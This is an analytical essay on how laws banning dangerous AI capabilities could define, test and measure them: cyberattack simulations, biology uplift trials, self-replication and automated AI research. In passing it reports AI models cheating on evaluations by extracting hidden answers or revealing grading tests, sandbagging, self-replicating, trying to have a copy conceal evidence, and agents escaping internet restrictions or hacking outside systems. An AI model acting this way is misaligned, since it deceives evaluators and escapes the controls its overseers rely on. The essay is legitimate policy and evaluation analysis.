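| Developing high-risk technology | Design, make, modify or procure technology that seriously endangers the public, such as a biological weapon | Whether a design on paper is enough |

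Renting a server for an hour costs only a few pounds, so a program that trades shares for its owner could arguably have the money skill. The manipulation skill must work largely regardless of what the victim is asked to do, so a tester would have to try many kinds of request, but could hardly ask volunteers to hurt themselves. The tester might instead see whether a chatbot can persuade volunteers to give up part of their fee, then estimate how well it would succeed with more harmful requests.

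The system must have each skill "independently". Under the draft, a system acts independently if human involvement is nominal, if people only supply resources, access or labor at the system's direction, or if they have no meaningful control over the important steps. Suppose a criminal gives an AI agent a stolen password and a target, then does nothing more. The agent acts independently, because the criminal supplied only access and a goal. If an experienced hacker chooses every step and has the AI write the code, the hacker is in control, so the AI isn't acting independently, even if it makes the hacker ten times faster.

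A test of what an AI can do independently suits people who fear systems acting on their own. It suits biological weapons less well, because an AI that helps trained scientists may be the bigger worry there. A novice who mixes chemicals exactly as a chatbot instructs is only providing labor, so the chatbot would count as independent. It's less clear whether it would still count if the novice checks its advice against a video and decides which to believe.

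None of the four definitions sets a pass mark. The bill's offenses depend on "material improvement" in a skill through training, and somebody would still have to design tests to measure it.

### Choosing the attack and the equipment

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built something close to what a cyberattack test would need. Taking over its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

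A test like this starts from a threat model, an account of who might attack whom and how. In AISI's version, the attacker already has access to the network of a small, weakly defended company. No defenders watch the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable systems on its own, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A ban meant to protect power stations would need a different test, or at least an additional one.

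AISI's test also doesn't quite match the bill. The bill's cyberattack skill is about gaining unauthorized access, but AISI gives the model its first access to the network. A developer's lawyer would certainly argue that the test therefore doesn't measure the skill in the bill. This argument is weak, because the model must still break into other machines on the network, but a drafter can rule it out by adding "or to extend access already obtained".

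The tester next chooses tasks that represent the threat. Short puzzles, in which a model finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting one weakness, are easy to run and score. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level ones. But a score on short puzzles is a poor guide to a long attack, because a real attack strings many steps together and small error rates compound. If a model got each step right 95% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish 32 steps in only 19% of runs (0.95^32). At 98% per step, it would finish in 52%. Models can often recover, so the real relation between per-step accuracy and overall success is less steep.

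Even on the long task, a tester could count steps completed or only complete takeovers. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Counting only complete takeovers gives Opus 4.6 a zero, although an attacker who gets halfway through a company's network may already have stolen something valuable.

The next choice is elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the network, and results were still improving at that limit. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes AISI's shorter tasks, which have a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple set of tools. AISI accepts that this understates what models can do. It keeps the cap because the best models succeed too often without it for their limits to be calculated,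 and because a constant cap makes old and new models comparable.

A researcher who wants to draw a trend has good reason to limit the test budget, but a regulator who used the same test would clear models that an attacker with a bigger budget could use. The budget has no natural upper limit, so the regulator needs to base it on the threat model, for instance on what a criminal gang would spend on one attack.

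Testers also have to interpret failures. Mythos Preview at first couldn't complete AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so testers learned very little about whether it could sabotage the equipment.

The test must also identify the exact version of the model. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had tested the early version, while others had seen results for the much stronger one. A certificate for "Mythos Preview" would have been useless here because it would not have shown which version was tested. Results should apply to one specific set of parameters and expire when somebody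 trains the model further.

### What ten runs can settle

Suppose the law bans a model that completes the attack at least half the time. Three successes in ten attempts suggest a rate of 30%, but a model with a true rate of 50% will sometimes succeed only three times in ten. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. Its lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

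What the law does with that range depends on who has to prove what.

| Result | 95% interval | Banned if the regulator must show at least 50%? | Banned unless the developer shows less than 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 1 of 10 | 0–45% | No | No |
| Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | 7–65% | No | Yes |
| Later version, 6 of 10 | 26–88% | No | Yes |

Ten runs therefore can't show whether either version of Mythos Preview meets a 50% pass mark, and the same is true for any result from two to eight successes. The example model's result is just low enough to put it below the mark, but one more success would have raised its upper limit to 56%. If the pass mark were 10%, the example model's legality would depend entirely on the burden of proof, because its true rate could plausibly be well under 10% or four times that.

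Ten runs are too few to prove that the later version of Mythos Preview is better at this attack. If the two versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least as wide as three successes against six would appear by chance about 37% of the time. AISI has better evidence from the second network, which only the later version completed.

More runs would help a lot. If a model's true rate is 60%, a regulator needs around 200 runs for an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 50%. At 100 million tokens each, 200 runs of the example model would take roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or about five days on 16 H100 chips. That is a small fraction of the compute used to train the model, and it seems reasonable to require that many runs before banning a product or allowing its sale.

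A drafter could then write that a model has cyberattack capability if it "completes a scheduled attack simulation in at least half of 200 runs, using the scheduled tools and up to 100 million tokens per run". A developer could apply that clause without guessing. But the developer needs a model to test, so the clause can govern release more easily than training. A ban on training would have to require tests on unfinished copies of the model, at intervals short enough to catch a sudden improvement.

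The interval also accounts only for chance variation between runs on one simulated network, The Last Ones. Two hundred runs would give a precise estimate for that network but wouldn't show whether the model does as well on a hospital's network or a bank's. A regulator would probably learn more from testing the model on several different networks than from hundreds of extra runs on the same one.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models did better than that trend predicted. AISI's shorter tasks include only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the token cap. A statute that named those tasks as its test would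 no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

### How the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It used the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

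| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a law banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be legal by the first method and illegal by the other two. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

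Counting the cheating as failure makes sense if the law is about writing software, since a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can write the program. It makes less sense if the law is about hacking, because planting code to reveal a hidden test is itself a small piece of hacking, done without being asked. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. A statute should specify how to treat cheating for each ability it names. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the statute or its regulations would have to fix the wording too. Mondaq reports AISI research suggesting that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

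METR did conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. The conclusion seems sensible to me, but it is a judgment, and a developer facing prison would want to know what would change it.

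METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on secret information. A regulator couldn't accept that arrangement for a test that decides whether a product is lawful.

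### Biology, where people are part of the test

Computers can simulate a network for a test, but they can't check whether somebody with an AI model could grow a virus. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week laboratory study with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. Participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

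The researchers had expected AI to make a large difference. One of them recalled in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at keeping cells alive (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further through most procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

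Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. It suggests that AI multiplied the novices' chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced their chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Hardly anyone finished the core tasks, so the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect there. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that roughly doubled success. If a law banned any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a virus, an eight-week trial with 153 people, the largest so far, would miss such a model almost two times out of three.

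The result is also weak evidence about the models of 2026. Most of the models tested came out before July 2025, and participants had four hours of training in using them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves, where older models explained the steps to a person. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They finished the trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026, so a regulator who waited for such a trial would often get results for the previous year's models.

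Developers have since run cheaper tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares an early version of the company's model Beam with a rival, Kimi K3. Novices used one or the other to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and assessors checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material help to novices, but it also reported a small sample and a significant outlier, which make the result too uncertain to support that conclusion.

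The comparison with Kimi K3 measures marginal risk, the danger that a new model adds to what people can already get. This is a fair way to assess one release, but as a legal threshold it would let abilities rise gradually, because each developer could show that its model was only slightly more helpful than the last one somebody else had released.

### Company thresholds as draft definitions

Large developers have already written capability thresholds that a drafter could copy. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

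| Threshold | What the model can do, in short | Terms left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | "Bottlenecks", "reasonably" |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | "Many", "well-protected" |
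| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly helps more expert teams to make and use novel weapons with far greater potential for harm | "Significantly", "novel" |

These are better than the UK draft's definitions in that they include part of the threat model. OpenAI's levels specify what kind of target the model must defeat, and Anthropic's specify whom it must help. CB-2 would cover a model that makes a team of virologists much more effective, but the UK draft would exclude it because of the word "independently".

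But none of them includes a test or a number. The example model probably falls short of High, since it succeeded only once in ten attempts, and on a network with no defenders, which is not a reasonably well-protected target. I say "probably" because nobody has tried the model on such a target. CB-1 is even harder to apply. If AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task, some people would call that significant help and others wouldn't, and Hong and colleagues' interval is wide enough to support either view.

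OpenAI's use of the Critical level shows how the standard of proof can affect when a ban applies. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the level. On September 1 it named Astra as its first model at Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. A law banning models "shown to have" Critical capability would have applied to Astra from September, at least three weeks later than a law banning models for which a developer "cannot rule out" that capability.

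A company can manage the difference. Crossing OpenAI's threshold changes the required safeguards, so OpenAI could tighten security while it was unsure and adjust later. Under a ban, whether the model may exist would depend on the same vague words. A drafter who copies them should probably also copy the graduated response, or add the tests and figures that the companies have left out.

### Whether AI crossed the self-replication line

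Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligent system would be capable of "replicating itself", although self-replication isn't one of the four skills in ControlAI's draft. Scientists from China and Western countries had proposed self-replication as a red line at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

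That December, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two models could already replicate themselves. They put each model on a computer that held the model's files, gave it software for running commands and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. In a 2025 follow-up, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems had replicated themselves.

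Skeptics replied that a short script can copy files and start a program, so the models had done nothing alarming. The Fudan group answered that the models had worked out the steps and dealt with obstacles such as missing files on their own, without being given a script. But the models didn't have to break out of anything, pay for a computer or avoid being switched off.

AISI tested those missing parts separately in 2025. Its tasks included obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's files out of a protected machine, setting up a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The best model at the time did well on most groups of tasks when it had ten attempts, but it had trouble with cloud companies' identity checks and with building copies that would last. AISI later reported that success rates on its replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

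METR considered the whole danger, which it calls rogue replication. It judged that modest improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create this risk, and it described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk improvement of that sort.

These findings are compatible because "able to copy itself" can mean two things. If it means starting a second copy when asked, on a helpful computer, then the Fudan group was right and models crossed the line in 2024. The example model, which its developer trained on coding, could very likely do it too. If it means escaping, paying its own costs and surviving while people try to shut it down, AISI's results are evidence that models have acquired many of the necessary skills, but success on separate parts doesn't guarantee success on the whole. The phrase in the Beijing statement fits the first meaning better, though I think most of the people it frightened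 were imagining the second.

A ban would have to choose between the two meanings. The first is easy to test for but would outlaw many ordinary models. The second is closer to the danger, but testers can't safely let a model try to survive on the open internet, so they have to infer whether it could from tests of the separate skills involved, as AISI did.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may not try its best on a test, though everything so far assumes that it does. It can sometimes tell from the artificial setting that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. The House of Lords Library uses the common term "sandbagging" for the possibility that AI systems underperform on tests to hide what they can do. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal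 evidence of misbehavior.

METR took some comfort from having seen this behavior, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behavior. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

In a test for a banned capability, success is stronger evidence than failure. If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, it can take over that network, whether or not it believes it is being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too few tokens. A law should therefore treat a dangerous result as close to conclusive and a reassuring one as provisional. Testers can strengthen a reassuring result by reading the model's reasoning, training it briefly on similar tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and making the test look more like ordinary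 work.

Tests between rival states have a further weakness. Scher and Thiergart note that an inspector must be sure the model being tested is the one the other side uses, without either side learning the other's secrets. They suggest running the test in a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, although current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. They add that solving the security problem would not make up for a poor test.

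Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer these problems by proposing a threshold well below the point of danger, just as engineers rate a bridge for far less than the load that would break it. If danger begins when a model succeeds in half its attacks on a defended network, a law could ban models that succeed in a tenth of their attacks on an undefended one. The margin would allow for some sandbagging, weak elicitation and bad luck.

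The simplest precautionary rule, a ban after any success, works badly, though. A model whose true success rate is 1% has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and about an 87% chance in 200 runs. The more thoroughly its developer tested it, the more likely it would be to become illegal, so developers would test as little as they could. To prevent this, the rule would need to fix the number of runs. Requiring the developer to show a low success rate also avoids the problem, but it can take many runs. To bring the upper end of the interval below 5%, a developer needs 72 runs without a single success.

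Any of these precautionary rules would also harm people who need the ability. The example model would be illegal, and its customers use it partly to test their own security. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding weaknesses with recent models, and some of those weaknesses would stay open for longer under a ban. Whether the ban is worth that harm depends on how far the threshold is below the danger point, which the tests can't yet locate.

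## Prohibiting and permitting kinds of training

No one can test a model's abilities before it exists, so a developer has usually done much of the training before anyone learns that the model is illegal. A legislature can act earlier by banning a kind of training. For example, it could forbid companies to reward a model for breaking into computers, regardless of what the finished model could do. A developer would know before it started whether it planned to use such training. But training meant for lawful purposes often teaches a model the same dangerous skills.

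### Five ways to mark off a category

Drafters have tried to separate dangerous training from other training by its data, rewards, aim and methods, and by the type of agent it produces. The examples below come from ControlAI's UK bill, MIRI's treaty draft and *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 *Science* article by Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two co-authors.

| Category | Text | Borderline case |
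|---|---|---|
| Data | UK bill, section 13: filter out material that improves a precursor skill | A bug report that explains both how to exploit a flaw and how to fix it |
| Reward | UK bill, section 13: do not reinforce a precursor skill | A fund that rewards a trading model for profit |
| Aim | UK bill, section 6: automated AI research and development | A coding assistant that an AI company uses to write its training programs |
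| Method | MIRI draft: research into the methods behind frontier models | A better way of cutting Welsh text into tokens |
| Type of agent | Cohen and co-authors: capable long-term planning agents | A coding agent that works alone for a day |

Section 13 of ControlAI's bill would require a minister to prescribe precautions for developers. Developers would have to screen their training data to reduce the amount of material liable to improve a precursor skill, such as hacking. The bill doesn't specify how large the reduction must be, so even removing a twentieth of the material would count as a reduction.

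Suppose 0.1% of the example model's 15 trillion training tokens, or 15 billion, are about breaking into computers. A filter that catches 90% of this text leaves 1.5 billion tokens, enough to fill thousands of books. If the filter also wrongly removes 1% of everything else, the developer loses about 150 billion harmless tokens. Many of them would probably come from pages about programming and running networks, which a coding assistant needs most.

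Filtering has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after a good deal of further training on the subject, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use the missing information when a prompt included it. A filter can remove rare facts about viruses without much harming the rest of a model's knowledge. Hacking depends more on general programming skill, so filtering would probably work less well there.

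A second precaution in section 13 would require developers to make sure that training doesn't "reward or reinforce" behavior that contributes to a precursor skill. This seems easier to check than data, because an inspector can read the software that assigns the rewards. If the software gives points for taking over a machine, the training plainly falls in the category. But an investment fund that rewards a trading model for profit also reinforces a precursor skill, since acquiring money is one of the four. The words "contributing to" widen the category further, because trying again after a failed attempt contributes to hacking and to nearly everything else a model does.

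A developer can also unintentionally reward a model for hacking. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol planting code to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. If a model does this during training and passes, its reward reinforces the trick. The developer has to find and close these loopholes during training, and can't establish beforehand that its rewards comply with the ban.

MIRI's treaty draft restricts research by method. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, which contains the draft's definitions, covers a "broad set of methods" for creating frontier models, including model designs, training algorithms, and ways of generating data, selecting data and splitting text into tokens. Scher and colleagues describe their research restrictions as narrowly targeted at work that advances towards ASI or undermines the agreement. Restrictions on everything in the definition would not be narrow, because they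 would cover a linguist's better tokenizer for Welsh and a researcher's improvements to the data filters that the UK bill requires.

The same definition leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. It therefore wouldn't cover a new harness, even though changing the harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A drafter who wants to stop abilities from growing would need to decide whether to cover such software too.

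Cohen and his co-authors wanted to bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They defined a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. They argued that nobody could safely test a sufficiently capable one, because it might recognize the test and behave well until the test was over. They therefore also wanted governments to control the resources needed to build one.

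That category was easier to apply in 2024, when most chatbots had learned mainly to imitate text and give short answers. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train the same kind of model on long tasks. The example model learned to plan a 32-step attack, which is long if the law counts steps but short if it counts time, since the model might finish in an hour. The paper's argument about testing still applies, but its category would now need a figure for "long", and most of the leading AI products might exceed it.

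### When ordinary training teaches a banned skill

Under section 7 of ControlAI's bill, a person commits a crime by intentionally doing something "designed to" develop ASI or make its development easier. This includes activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment.

The example model's developer used reinforcement learning on both coding and security tasks, and the ban applies differently to each. Some security tasks reward the model for getting into a simulated machine, and nobody writes such a task by accident. The developer can point out that its customers use the model to test their own security, but under the bill, intended benefits are no defense. The developer's lawyer might add that the owner of a simulated network has agreed to the attack, so the model never learns "unauthorized" access. A court would probably reject this argument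 because it would excuse any training on a simulation.

A better argument rests on the word "independently" in the definition of the hacking skill. If a human analyst chose every important step during training, the developer could say that it was building an assistant for analysts. The training records would show whether an analyst had chosen those steps. But the example model completed its simulated attack alone, so the argument looks weak here.

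The coding tasks are harder to classify. They are meant to make the model write better software, and any improvement at hacking is a by-product, which "designed to" would normally exclude. The bill can still cover these tasks in two ways. It has a separate offense of reckless disregard, for which it presumes a substantial risk once a material improvement has occurred. The precautions in section 13 also cover abilities that aren't precursor skills but are "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in one.

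Coding is the obvious example of such an ability, because a programmer who can find the mistake that makes a program crash can often find the mistake that lets an intruder in. Section 13 requires the developer to identify and manage these abilities, but the bill doesn't explain what managing them involves. A lenient minister could accept a monthly hacking test, while a strict one could require the developer to stop whenever the score rose. The minister would also have to publish the threat models behind the precautions, give reasons for thinking the precautions are no more restrictive than necessary, and review all this at least every six months. This procedure is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision, how strict to be, until after Parliament has voted.

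Supporters can compare this duty to pollution law, which requires a factory to filter its smoke even though the smoke is unintended. Nobody has to prove a bad purpose or expects perfectly clean air. The comparison works as long as developers have a similar way to reduce unwanted capabilities. If no one knows how to train a model to program well without also making it good at hacking, the only options are to accept the hacking ability or stop training models to program well.

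The penalty for ignoring the precautions is a fine. In the bill's May 2026 text, the clause that sets the fine refers to the wrong subsection, the one about the minister's duty to review the precautions. A court might correct the mistake, but judges are reluctant to do so in criminal law. The version introduced in September may have already corrected it.

### How much improvement is "material"

An improvement is material under the bill if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. An increase has to be measured from a starting point, and a drafter could choose at least three.

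| Compared with | Effect on the example model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before the training | Pre-training is a material improvement in everything | Covers almost every language model |
| The developer's previous model | Depends on what the developer sold last year | A newcomer has no previous model |
| The best model already available | Probably no material improvement, since others hack better | Lets every company catch up with the leader |

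The bill's wording best fits a comparison with the same model before training, because it refers to an increase in "the AI system's capacity". A new model starts as random numbers and can't form a sentence. After pre-training on general text, it can explain how a password attack works, and an expert might well call that a meaningful increase in its capacity. A court could avoid the absurd result of banning general pre-training by holding that it isn't designed to improve hacking, but the reckless offense would remain.

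Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning makes more sense. Suppose it completed the simulated attack in none of ten runs before and one of ten afterwards. That is almost no evidence of improvement, because a model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row about a third of the time. But if the average number of steps completed rose from 6 to 14, most experts would probably call the improvement material, even if the model still rarely completed the whole attack.

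A developer could also improve its model in small steps. If each round of training raised the success rate by two percentage points, twenty rounds would take it from 10% to 50%. A tester would need nearly 4,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the step from 10% to 12%. Each round would look immaterial. A drafter can prevent this by measuring all improvement from a fixed date or version.

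### Evidence of purpose

Where a category depends on what training is designed to do, a regulator needs evidence of the design. Company statements are a poor source, since any developer can describe its product as a programming assistant. Records made during training are better. An inspector could look at:

- the list of training tasks and the share of computation that went to each
- the software that calculates rewards
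- the scores that managers followed while training was under way, and which version they then chose to keep
- contracts and messages about who wanted the ability.

The choice of which version to keep may be the most useful of these kinds of evidence. Developers save many copies of a model during training. If two copies write software equally well and a manager keeps the one that is better at breaking into networks, that is good evidence that the company wanted the skill. A hacking score alone proves little, because a careful company measures the skill to limit it. The company's response to a rising score is more informative.

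MIRI's draft would give inspectors some of this evidence in advance for the larger runs it permits. The UK bill relies more on inspections of companies that are already under suspicion or covered by its precautions. Both would give companies a reason to write less down. Requiring developers to keep task lists, reward software and saved copies for a set period would partly solve that problem.

### AI that works on AI

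Campaigners worry most about AI that improves AI. Scher and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which AI systems doing AI research produce a substantially superhuman system within months or a few years. They want to halt progress before anyone builds systems that could do this.

The UK bill calls such an aim a precursor accelerant, meaning a scientific or technological objective that would make ASI significantly more likely or more feasible. The minister must list automated AI research and development as one. ControlAI defines it as the objective of enabling AI systems with "material autonomy" to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent". The work ranges from forming hypotheses and designing rewards to manufacturing chips. Under section 14, intentionally engaging in activities that fit the description carries the same maximum penalty as building a superintelligence.

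An AI system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, designs or methods of the research, and a person has not specified or approved these before each material stage. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 experiments in the evening, a researcher approves the list, and the system runs them overnight. Under this wording, the system lacks material autonomy even if the researcher did not read the list. Elsewhere in the bill, a system can have a precursor skill independently even when a person takes a "nominal or perfunctory" part. Section 6 has no such phrase, but a drafter could add it.

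It is also unclear whether the 200 experiments are one material stage or 200. If each experiment is a stage, a person has to approve all 200, and the company loses most of the speed it wanted. If the whole night counts as one stage, a month of experiments might also count as one.

Applying the phrase "substantial extent" requires a measure, and companies have published several. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. The table shows how the ban would apply if a regulator read "substantial" as a quarter of the work or as half.

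| Anthropic's measure | Result | At least a quarter? | At least half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Work that Claude leads, February 2026 | Under 1% | No | No |
| Work that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | Yes, barely | No |

The choice of measure therefore matters at least as much as the percentage. Code is easy to count, but a person may have decided what every line should do. Leadership is closer to what worries campaigners, but somebody has to judge who led each piece of work. Anthropic notes that it used its own models for this. A company could also change the result by changing which tasks it records. If Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks and the company starts recording 30 routine meetings as tasks led by people, Claude's share falls to 20% although the research hasn't changed.

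OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported in September that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention. The system does much research but probably lacks material autonomy, because people specify its tasks.

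OpenAI may be more exposed because the same post sets March 2028 as its target date for an automated AI researcher. Section 14 bans work towards an objective that section 6 describes, and OpenAI would have trouble denying that it had such an objective after publishing that target. Anthropic's 26% looks more like a description of current practice. Under a rule about aims, OpenAI could be in breach before its system works, while a company that gradually automated its research without announcing a goal might have a defense.

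The bill also doesn't require the research to be good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents still carried out much of a research project, so a regulator would have to decide whether bad research counts towards a substantial extent.

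### AI research in the Sanders–Casar bill

The Sanders–Casar bill bans AI systems based on what they can do, whatever their makers intend. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the bill, quotes its text. The bill defines a "precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of the six, and deployment inside a company counts.

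The two bills would therefore treat the same laboratory differently. A laboratory that has a model capable of AI research but uses it only to answer customers' questions breaks the American rule, but probably not the British one. A laboratory that tries to automate research with a model that isn't good enough may break the British rule, but probably not the American one.

Casar has described the target as recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams explains as AI building more advanced versions of itself without human input. He refers to AI that develops new AI "instead of humans" in a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both descriptions suggest that people are no longer involved in the work. The words "greatly accelerate" are much easier to meet, since a tool can speed up researchers who remain in charge.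 According to Reason, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the bill, without a definition.

A measurement published in November shows how vague "greatly" is. Reason reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in the company's research. If "mostly" simply means more than half of the increase, progress without AI would have been less than 1.5 times the earlier rate, so using AI multiplied the pace by between about 1.3 and 2. A prosecutor could cite the top of that range as great acceleration, while a defense lawyer could argue that an increase of about a third is modest.

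Reason argues that the dispute hardly matters, because the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, and the sponsors' press release claims that today's models can do that. This is a fair point against the drafting. But a court might read "automate the process" as doing all of it, just as an automated factory is more than a factory with some machines, and it wouldn't have to adopt the sponsors' description of current models. On that reading, the example model probably wouldn't count as automating research. Whether a good coding assistant "greatly" accelerates AI research would depend on which laboratory bought it. The model may also have another listed trait, which Reason describes as getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

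Casar now wants a "skinny bill" that deals only with recursive self-improvement. Its drafter would have to choose whether to ban the ability, the aim or the practice. A ban on the practice would probably be the easiest to enforce. A clause could forbid developers from starting a training experiment above a stated size unless a named person had reviewed and approved its design, and require a record of how long the review took. That wouldn't stop AI from helping with research, which may disappoint the bill's supporters, but an inspector could check compliance without deciding what "greatly" means.

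### The pauses that companies chose for themselves

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training after their AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. To do so, they had to divide training into categories. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks) for several weeks and halted external tests of hacking.

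OpenAI chose a different category in September, after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and, according to Press Trust of India, said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Tool use means a model operates other software, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The table applies the three categories to the example model, assuming it is one of the company's most capable.

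| Category | Pre-training on text | Reinforcement learning on coding | Reinforcement learning on network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
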